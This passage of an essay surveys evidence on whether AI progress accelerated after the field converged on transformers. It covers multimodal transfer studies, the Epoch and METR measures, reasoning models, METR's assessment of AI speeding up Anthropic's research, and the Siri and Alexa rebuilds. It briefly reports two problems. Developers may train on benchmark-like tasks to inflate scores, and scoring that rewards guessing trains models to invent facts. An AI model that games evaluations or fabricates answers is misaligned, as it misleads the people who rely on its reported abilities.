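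Khandelwal and colleagues tested text, images and audio together in 268 training runs, on models with between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters. They estimated how much each kind of data helps or harms the learning of each of the others:

| Added data | Effect on text | Effect on images | Effect on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Audio | +0.15 | +0.13 | – |

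Multiplying the amount of target data by e^(*vh*), where *v* is one of these coefficients and *h* is the added data's share of all tokens, gives the effective amount of target data. If a company trains a model on a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, images make up one eleventh of the total. With a coefficient of −0.56, the multiplier is e^(−0.56/11), or 0.95, so the model learns text as if it had seen only 950 billion text tokens. The small positive effects of audio varied so much between fits that Khandelwal and colleagues treat them as zero.

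Training one model on several kinds of data also leaves less of the network's capacity for each. When text made up a tenth of the training data, the model learned it as if it had only 66 per cent of its parameters. At the same share, the figure was 47 per cent for images and 19 per cent for audio. By this measure, a model with ten billion parameters whose training data is a tenth audio learns audio as well as an audio-only model with 1.9 billion.

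Text made the model better at describing pictures (+0.40) but worse at generating them (−0.72). The average for images doesn't show this difference, so these results may be less damaging to the unification argument than they look.

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University found much more synergy between text and visual data. They trained models from scratch on text, video and captioned pictures. Adding video to 520 billion tokens of text slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Adding captioned pictures did some harm, perhaps because captions are written in unusual English. Text also improved the model's ability to generate pictures, the opposite of what Khandelwal and colleagues found.

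In one experiment, a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures. Other models trained on only 20 billion tokens of such questions, plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned pictures or plain text, and all of them answered more accurately than the first. In a similar test, a model learned to predict what a moving robot would see next. It did about as well when navigation data made up 1 per cent of its training data as when it made up much more. A company that wants a model for one task may therefore do better to start with one trained on many kinds of data.

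*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, calculated how much more computation a language model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model when it also trains on image data. The model needed 4.7 per cent more in total with one image-data token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9 per cent more with three. At the lower ratio, the image data took up computation equal to 9.5 per cent of the text-only budget, so the text part must have needed 4.8 per cent less than in the text-only model. This saving offset about half the computation used for the image data, though that data included captions and other writing, which may account for some of the saving.

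Wu and colleagues also gave their models 16 tests of text ability. Average scores hardly changed when the researchers added images, but scores rose on text-only puzzles about mazes and maps. The gain was negligible in the smallest models and grew with model size. The models apparently learned something about space from pictures and applied it to text, which is the kind of transfer Raskin had in mind.

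Even so, a model trained on plenty of pictures and sound has not necessarily learned to combine them. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) showed this with pictures of digits and recordings of people saying digits. In one task, the model had to add the digit in a picture to the digit in a recording and give the last digit of the sum. If the picture shows a 7 and the recording says "five", the answer is 2. Neither the picture nor the recording alone gives any clue to the answer. Training on more separate pictures and recordings never improved the results. Only examples containing both did, and even then the model did no better than guessing until it had been trained on roughly 3,000 different pairs, many of them repeatedly. Pooling two fields' data is therefore not enough for tasks that need both, and someone has to collect examples that contain both together.

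Khandelwal and Tong reached different conclusions about generating pictures, even though one researcher, Luke Zettlemoyer, worked on both projects. The two groups represented pictures differently and trained their models to generate them in different ways, and such choices can apparently change the effect from harmful to beneficial. The experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose makers keep their training recipes secret. Competition for room inside a model should ease as it grows, so there may be more transfer in the commercial models than these experiments suggest.

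### Robots that learn from other robots

Pooling data is hard in robotics because robots differ in their joints, hands and cameras. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a project called Open X-Embodiment, which put data from 22 robots at 21 institutions into one format, covering 527 skills. A model called RT-1-X, trained on this data, beat the original method in four of the five settings where the robot had little data of its own. In settings with plenty of data, RT-1-X did not beat a model trained for that robot alone.

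*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Google's own tests. Adding other robots' data alone helped ALOHA, a robot with a large dataset, less than it helped a two-armed Franka robot with a moderate one. A special training technique increased the benefit for both. A humanoid robot could also perform some skills that appeared only in the data from ALOHA, a very different machine.

Robots still learn better from their own data than from data collected from people or other robots. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a robot that was taught to clear a table. It scored 25 per cent with recordings of people doing the job and 65 per cent with its own data. Four hundred demonstrations by a different robot arm also helped, but less than the robot's own data did.

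Pooling data can also do harm. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), four-legged robots gained from shared data, but two-legged robots, which had few similar machines in the pool, became much worse. This happened only when the pool contained many poor performances. *X-Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier methods of adding human demonstrations often made robots perform worse than training on robot data alone, and that the harm disappeared when the researchers used only movements the robot could physically make. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) found that demonstrations of different robots doing similar tasks transferred better than a more varied set of unrelated demonstrations.

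The robot studies suggest that sharing helps most where data is scarce. If so, merging fields would help those that are behind more than those that are ahead. This matters for forecasts because weaker fields could catch up quickly without the best systems improving any faster.

### Ten fields at three per cent

Harris's "one curve" is easy to put into numbers. Suppose there are ten fields, each of which improves by 3 per cent a year through its own work. Let *t* be the share of each field's gain that carries over to every other field. One field's total gain in a year is then

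1.03 × (1 + 0.03*t*)⁹ − 1

| Share that carries over (*t*) | Gain in one year | Level after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 1.3 |
| One fifth | 9% | 2.3 |
| All | 34% | 19 |

Growth is exponential in every row, even the one where the fields share nothing, so the merger speeds up exponential growth but does not cause it. The size of the speed-up depends almost entirely on *t*. If everything carries over, ten years of work produce a world that people would hardly recognise. If one fifth does, progress is about three times as fast as before, which is impressive but much less alarming. None of the experiments above measures *t* for AI as a whole. They show some large benefits and some harm, so it is unsafe to assume that everything carries over.

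Gains from shared hardware should count only once. Suppose two of the three percentage points come from faster chips that all ten fields buy. Each field already benefits from those chips and can't gain the same improvement again from its neighbours. Only the remaining point can spread, so even full transfer gives 1.02 × 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or about 13 per cent a year instead of 34. Similarly, if two fields discover the same trick, it counts only once.

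The value of *t* can also be negative. If each field's 3 per cent gain made every other field 0.6 per cent worse, all ten would get about 2 per cent worse each year. In practice developers would notice and go back to training separate models, so harmful transfer is more likely to limit the merger than to reverse progress.

### Where the fields are still apart

Many systems that accept both pictures and text join two networks. One, trained separately on images, turns a picture into lists of numbers, and the other, a language model, takes these in along with the words. Wu and colleagues still described this as the dominant approach in July 2026. It saves money because developers can reuse networks they have already trained. But Shukor and colleagues found no inherent advantage in it when they trained everything from scratch. Models without a separate image network did equally well, and slightly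 better at small sizes, so the fields could merge further.

In other respects some separation seems useful. The models that Tong and colleagues trained predict text one token at a time, but they produce pictures by diffusion, starting with random noise and removing it in steps. This method doesn't fit Raskin's account of images as a language in which a model predicts the next piece. The researchers also gave text and images separate weights in part of each layer. Perplexity on text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and the pictures improved too.

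Tong and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts network without assigning its parts to text or images in advance. Most parts came to specialize in text, especially in the early layers, while more of the parts in later layers handled images or both. Khandelwal and colleagues looked for a similar division in their own networks and did not find one. A seemingly single model may therefore contain partly separate ones, depending on how its makers built it.

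### The criticism that AI has become a monoculture

Koch and Peterson compare AI research to a farm that has given up variety for a large harvest of a single crop. They argue that deep learning crowded out other lines of research as it advanced, and that benchmarks encouraged this because they reward whatever raises the score now. The drawbacks they list include models that nobody can explain, rising use of electricity, and datasets too large for anyone to clear of social bias. They also think the successes of this monoculture challenge the common belief that science needs researchers who are free to explore.

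Klinger and colleagues tried to measure the narrowing in a 2020 study, which the OECD essay summarises. They identified about 100,000 AI papers among 1.8 million scientific articles and analysed the range of topics in their abstracts. The range widened from the late 2000s, stopped growing in the mid-2010s and then began to shrink, even though the number of papers was rising fast. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, and other researchers cited company papers more. The change began before the transformer existed, so deep learning in general is a more likely cause than the transformer.

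A narrower field may be more efficient, with fewer people wasting their careers on dead ends. The OECD essay concedes that the study can't rule this out, but argues that variety works like insurance, because researchers who discover a serious flaw in the main approach will need an alternative that somebody has kept working on. AI has needed one before, when a few people carried on with neural networks while the money went to expert systems.

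## Whether progress sped up after the fields merged

If merging AI's fields sped up progress, measurements should show faster progress after 2017 than before. The most widely shared graphs of AI progress can't be used to check this because their data start too late. A few older data series cover both periods, but each tracks only one task or one input to AI development.

### Measurements that span 2017

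In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition with a network whose first guess was wrong for about 37 per cent of the pictures. The best networks of 2017 got about 17 per cent wrong, and in 2022 Google's CoCa, a transformer, got 9 per cent wrong. The error rate fell by about 14 per cent a year in the five years before 2017 and by about 12 per cent a year in the five years after. Progress did not speed up in the later period, when vision researchers took up the transformer.

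Progress in speech recognition slowed after rapid early gains from deep learning. Between 2017 and 2020, IBM cut its word error rate only from 5.5 to 4.7 per cent on Switchboard and from 10.3 to 7.8 per cent on CallHome. By 2017 its error rate on Switchboard was already close to that of careful human transcribers. IBM's 2020 record came from a recurrent network, three years after the transformer appeared.

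Translation researchers use a score from 0 to 100 called BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a machine's translation shares with a human one. On a standard English-to-German test, the best system of 2014 scored 20.7 and the first transformer scored 28.4 in 2017, a gain of about 2.6 points a year. In 2018, researchers at Facebook and Google gained another 6.6 points in one year by training a transformer on a great deal of extra text, which they made by machine-translating German sentences into English. After that the record hardly moved. The jump is clear and came at the right time, but Google had designed the transformer for translation, so the jump did not come from pooling separate fields.

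The computation that developers use to train models did start growing faster, but before the fields merged. The big change came with deep learning, and the transformer added little to it. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that training computation had doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and about every six months since then, or fourfold a year. Globaia, a group that publishes charts of global trends, gives the same rate since 2010 and a fivefold yearly rate since 2020.

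None of this proves that progress failed to speed up. A test score can't exceed 100 per cent, so progress on any one test looks slow as scores near that limit, regardless of progress elsewhere. Researchers then switch to a harder test, so the old series of scores ends and can't show whether progress later sped up.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, gets round this problem by joining many tests into a single scale. It borrowed the method from education, where examiners need to compare students who sat papers of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

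expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Software adjusts all these numbers together until the formula matches the published scores as closely as possible.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 50 per cent on the easy one and 10 per cent on the hard one. Model B was tested only on the hard one and scores 50 per cent. The formula puts B 22 points above A and predicts that B would score 90 per cent on the easy one. In this way, a 2026 model can be rated 50 points above a 2023 model even if no single test would suit both.

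Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results come in, so old scores can change. An earlier edition gave GPT-4 a score of 125.8, nearly four points higher. The formula also sets the spacing between scores, so a ten-point gain near the top may not represent the same improvement as one near the bottom. More seriously, developers know what kinds of task the benchmarks contain and train their models on similar ones, so the index can rise faster than the models' usefulness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own daily work. None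 of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures progress in human working time. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of this kind to the model's successes and failures:

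chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours. It would succeed four times out of five only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of that horizon. Those two figures imply a *b* of about 0.41, which gives the model a 69 per cent chance on a three-hour task and a 31 per cent chance on a 48-hour one.

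Globaia's chart of METR's data shows the horizon rising from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours by April 2026. From 2023 onwards, it doubled every 129 days, or grew about sevenfold each year. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that an update in January 2026 raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still very few for measuring the best models.

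METR also had few tasks in the middle of its range. In 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. The critique also argues that the horizon may add little to a plain percentage of correct answers, because the formula almost automatically gives a longer horizon to a model that gets more tasks right.

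The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. According to a list by METR's own researchers, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, few require careful use of a limited resource, and the surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them. By contrast, a software engineer who deletes a customer's records can't simply try again, and her colleagues keep editing the program while she works on it.

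### An acceleration seven years after the transformer

Both series show progress speeding up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR's horizon began to grow about 40 per cent faster in October 2024. But METR's series starts two years after the transformer appeared, and Epoch's starts only in December 2021, with very uncertain estimates before 2023, so neither can show whether the pace changed in 2017.

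The dates still fit the unification argument poorly. By April 2024, the transformer was nearly seven years old, and the period in which Karpathy saw the fields converge had ended more than two years earlier. Something more recent is a more likely cause, although a merger can have delayed effects.

Epoch AI suggests that reasoning models may explain the faster progress. These are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Developers give the model problems whose answers software can check, such as equations or programs, let it try each one many times, and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. This kind of trial and error is called reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for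 models without this training.

Epoch AI also fitted several curves to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three measures showed strong evidence of an acceleration, and for those three the best predictions came from a pair of separate straight lines. This suggests a single speed-up rather than continuous acceleration.

Reasoning models don't fit the dates perfectly either, because they arrived five months after Epoch AI's turning point. The gap may not mean much, since Epoch's method is designed to find a single moment of change and, as Epoch acknowledges, a real acceleration might be gradual.

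Harris and Raskin could fairly reply that the merger may have contributed to the acceleration, if the acceleration came from reinforcement learning. That method developed in another part of AI, where researchers used it for programs that play games and control robots. Companies then applied it to language models, which is the kind of borrowing Karpathy described in 2021. But the fields had shared a design for several years without such an acceleration, and reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so it helped mathematics and programming far more than tasks like writing a condolence letter.

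### Whether scores rise together

An advance that helps every field should raise scores on very different tests at once, and scores do largely rise together. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed about 100 language models in 2024 and found that a single dimension accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the differences in their scores on standard benchmarks. Models that were good at grade-school arithmetic were usually also good at general knowledge and programming.

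This is consistent with the unification argument, but also with other explanations. Among children aged five to twelve, those with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and more schooling. Similarly, newer AI models have more parameters, data and computation than older ones, all of which raise scores in both arithmetic and programming, so the two can improve together even if progress in one doesn't help the other. Only experiments that add one kind of training and test for gains in other skills can distinguish these explanations, and their results have been mixed.

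Models also differ in stable ways that the common factor doesn't capture. Epoch found one such difference and jokingly called it "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models tended to be better at long computer tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision, than their general level would suggest. Some tests are also easy for nearly all people but hard for models, so a single scale can't sensibly rank both people and models.

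The newest models are uneven too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores, in per cent:

| | Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | Simulated two-armed robot (RoboDojo) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5 | 29.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9 | 64.9 |

GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Fable 5.1 in programming but barely ahead of it in controlling the robot. Fable 5.2 then more than doubled the robot score but improved much less in programming. If a single common factor drove both scores, they would have risen more evenly.

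The robot score is nevertheless some of the best evidence Harris and Raskin have. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and that it improved even on robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. In 2017 few people would have expected a model developed from chatbots to compete with robotics software. However, Anthropic sells the model, and the benchmark uses a simulation, which avoids physical problems such as slipping and breakage.

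### Marcus and the wall

People have announced the end of this progress several times. Gary Marcus, who described the Tesla and the stop sign, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws measured only how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that the laws might not hold forever. He wrote that deep learning suited jobs where rough results would do, because large models were unreliable and made things up. He proposed combining neural networks with the older kind of AI that manipulates symbols by rules.

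OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. Mathematics is a good measure of the progress that followed, because Marcus's critics and supporters both regarded it as a test of reasoning. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems, and its hardest tier takes specialists a long time. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10 per cent of that tier as recently as early 2026. GPT-5.5 then solved about 75 per cent and Claude Fable 5 solved 88 per cent. The prediction of a wall was wrong about what neural networks would be able to do.

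Today's models often write an ordinary program and run it to get an answer. Marcus argued in 2025 that he had recommended this combination, and he claimed some credit for the progress. He is partly right, because the software that runs the program follows hand-written rules. But a neural network writes the program, which is the step that used to fail.

His complaint about reliability still holds. Models can now do much harder tasks, but their reliability has not improved at the same rate. The gap between 12 hours and 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 reflects this, as does Hong's finding that the best models of November 2026 could not replace one of Epoch's employees.

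His complaint about invented facts also still holds, in a weaker form. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explained in 2025 why the problem persists. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of guessing someone's birthday therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting it doesn't know, so developers who train for high scores train models to guess. OpenAI compared two small reasoning models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of them and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer one, from the GPT-5 family, declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, but it also got slightly fewer right. Bengio and colleagues still listed fabricated information among the failures of leading systems in 2026.

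### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 the doubts came from inside the industry. The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that "there is no wall".

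The reports were accurate about pre-training. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, was the company's largest model but did worse at competition mathematics than a much smaller reasoning model. Epoch's figure of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training also supports the reports. But readers who concluded that AI was stalling were mistaken, because companies had already found another way to improve their models. OpenAI had released o1-preview, a reasoning model, two months before The Information's article appeared.

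Some forecasters then expected the gains from reasoning models to run out as well. *Improvements in ‘reasoning’ AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds* (Wiggers, 2025) reported an Epoch analysis which concluded that these gains could slow within a year. A company that uses 1 per cent of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold only twice before it reaches 100 per cent, and further growth then depends on buying more computers. By September 2026, more than a year later, Epoch's index showed no slowdown.

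### Why GPT-5 felt small

Altman raised expectations very high for GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025. He had told the podcaster Theo Von that the model answered a question he couldn't, and that this made him feel "useless relative to the AI". The day before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a "PhD-level expert" in any subject.

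Many users were disappointed or angry, and Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". On the day of the launch, OpenAI had removed its older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, whose friendlier manner some people had grown attached to. Bars in the launch presentation's charts did not match their numbers. GPT-5 was also several models, and software sent easy questions to a quick one and hard questions to a slow one that reasoned. That software broke down on the first day, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

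On the index, however, GPT-5 was a big improvement on GPT-4. In the edition where Epoch AI gives GPT-4 125.8 points, GPT-5 scores about 24 points higher. But o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, was already within 2 points of GPT-5. On a test where o3-pro scored 50 per cent, the index formula (with *a* at 0.1 again) predicts 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 10 per cent for GPT-4. People who had followed every release compared GPT-5 with o3-pro, so they saw only a small improvement.

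Such small steps had become normal. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder reports that the lead then changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, with a typical model holding it for about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress is 2 points. A company that gives its model a major new version number after a step of that size will disappoint people, even if the steps add up quickly.

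This can't be the whole explanation, because most of ChatGPT's users had never tried o3-pro, which was available only on expensive plans. Altman said that fewer than 1 per cent of free users used a reasoning model on a given day before the launch, and 7 per cent did afterwards. The other 93 per cent were mostly comparing one quick model with another. They also asked for help with tasks such as recipes and emails, which the old model already did well, so a better one had little room to impress them. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi makes the same observation about the leading model of November 2026, which he considers no better than a cheaper one for "a thousand household uses".

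GPT-5's reception was therefore poor evidence that progress had stopped. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, and that gap took 15 months, compared with 29 months for the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Altman's comparison with a PhD was still misleading, because a chemist with a doctorate can be trusted to say when a question is outside her field, and GPT-5 could not.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

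A faster trend could come from a one-time gain from a new method, such as training models to reason, or from a loop in which better models help build still better ones. The loop would be a step towards takeoff in the strict sense. By late 2026, AI companies claimed the loop had partly begun.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Programming is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much research. One simple economic model multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance:

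research output = code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*)

If code and everything else matter equally, *s* is one half, and eight times as much code yields 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard models and found that all of them implied more than a doubling. Some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that each new line is worth as much as an old one, but a programmer who can produce code with little effort will probably accept longer programs and write ones that weren't worth writing before. If half of the extra code adds nothing to the research, the same formula gives about a doubling.

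Experiments on programmers have found smaller effects. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned whether experienced developers could use AI, and they took 19 per cent longer with it. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits 4 per cent less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included zero. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most were the most likely to be missing from the experiment.

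Much stronger evidence came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined unreleased models' scores and conducted about 15 interviews. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, 1.9 times the old pace (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

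Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and that it falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its speedup was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But 1.4 is too low if the rivals had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks.

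Staff gave far higher estimates of AI's help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and wording, and concluded that it was little evidence of the overall risk. If a company's researchers were really 12 times as productive in everything that matters, it would presumably be improving its models by more than a factor of two.

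Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster.

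Unlike most past AI promises, Anthropic's public account of its progress may have been too modest. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall. Independent forecasters had also been too cautious. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

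If AI's help gave Anthropic a one-off boost and the new pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if each improvement speeds up the next, the pace will keep rising. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) entered METR's estimate into their model of this feedback loop. They took 80 per cent of a doubling to be a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2^0.8) from AI alone, which put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway progress that several of them had written. Globaia reports that their model gives four to five years' worth of progress in 2027. All six now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows down. But the model assumes a loop, and METR's data fit a one-off jump equally well.

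METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit and it may have missed some. It also found that AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Research could move much faster if AI did not have to wait for people to choose experiments and interpret the results.

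The best evidence against a runaway acceleration comes from companies other than Anthropic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. The tasks that models could complete there were far shorter than METR's benchmark suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not published the same detail, so he and METR may both be right about the firms they studied.

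Both may also be right about the kind of work they measured. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer can check whether the model has succeeded and reinforcement learning therefore works best. Naam's data include vague requests, changing plans and colleagues who change their minds. The first kind of work can sustain a feedback loop for a while, but choosing which experiment should get a month of a company's computing time is the second kind.

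## Siri and Alexa rebuilt on language models, 2024 to 2026

Requests at home are often as vague as the office work in Naam's data. Someone who says the bathroom is damp probably wants the fan on, but the first voice assistants could not work that out. Between 2024 and 2026, Apple and Amazon rebuilt Siri and Alexa around language models. The companies, many of the homes and the demand for music, timers and lights stayed the same, so the rebuild is the closest thing to a direct test of Harris's claim that experience with the old Siri is a poor guide to the new technology.

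### Apple's delay and its agreement with Google

On 10 June 2024, Apple presented a Siri that would draw on the user's personal information and carry out actions within and across apps. TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* (2025) reports that Apple expected to deliver it in the following months. Celebrities were already showing off the feature in advertisements for the newest iPhones, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Confirms Delayed Launch of Personalized Siri Features*.

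On 7 March 2025, Apple admitted that the work was "going to take us longer than we thought" and promised the features "in the coming year" (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). Bloomberg then obtained details of an internal meeting. *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes its report that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time. The Ringer's figure for early Siri was also about two-thirds, and Apple had released that version anyway. The two figures cover different tasks, since the 2011 Siri did not search users' email for things like hotel bookings, but Apple seems to have become stricter about what it would release.

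Apple then turned to Google, its main rival in phone software. In a joint statement that Google (2026) published on 12 January, the two companies said Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models, which Apple had judged to be "the most capable foundation" available. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) mentions an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

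Apple (2026) unveiled the result, Siri AI, on 8 June and called it "rebuilt from the ground up". It can search the owner's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and act in several apps. Apple released it to the public in software updates on 14 September, 27 months after the first presentation. Like the original Siri, it arrived as a beta. It needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer and worked only in English until late October. Apple did not offer it in China or, at first, on iPhones in the European Union.

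### Alexa+ and Amazon's figures

Amazon had demonstrated an Alexa with a language model before Apple's presentation. In the demonstration, Dave Limp asked it about his favourite football team and had it write a message inviting friends to watch the next game (Fortune, 2024). Amazon said American customers could try it soon, but in June 2024 they were still waiting. The company announced Alexa+ in February 2025, according to Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus*, and gradually gave customers access over the following year.

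In February 2026, Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States (Amazon, 2026). It costs $19.99 a month but is free with Prime, which costs about $15 a month, so hardly anyone has a reason to pay for it separately. Amazon therefore still has to judge Alexa's earnings largely by its effect on Prime and shopping, as it did with the old version. By the end of October, Amazon had brought Alexa+ to 12 more countries (Amazon, 2026), but it had moved beyond the trial stage only in Canada.

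Amazon says that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as they did with the old Alexa. In Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, a director of Prime adds that they complete three times as many purchases and use it for recipes five times as often. Amazon published no method for these figures. Most of the early users had asked for access, so they were probably keener than average. Amazon also did not say what counts as an interaction. If every reply counts, misunderstandings raise the total, because people have to repeat themselves. One reviewer had to tell Alexa+ four times that he wanted to order through Grubhub, a food delivery service. Amazon did not give the number of purchases either, and few people regularly shopped through the old Alexa, so three times as many may still be a small number.

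Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa, made a narrower claim in A3's interview *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*. He said that customers listened to 25 per cent more music after switching than they had before. Following the same people is a better comparison, but this figure also has no published method.

In May 2026 Amazon renamed Rufus, the chatbot on its shopping site, "Alexa for Shopping". Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) reports Amazon's figure of more than 400 million users over 12 months. That figure is for the shopping chatbot, not Alexa+, for which the Prime director spoke of "tens of millions" of members in March.

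### The timer in the new design

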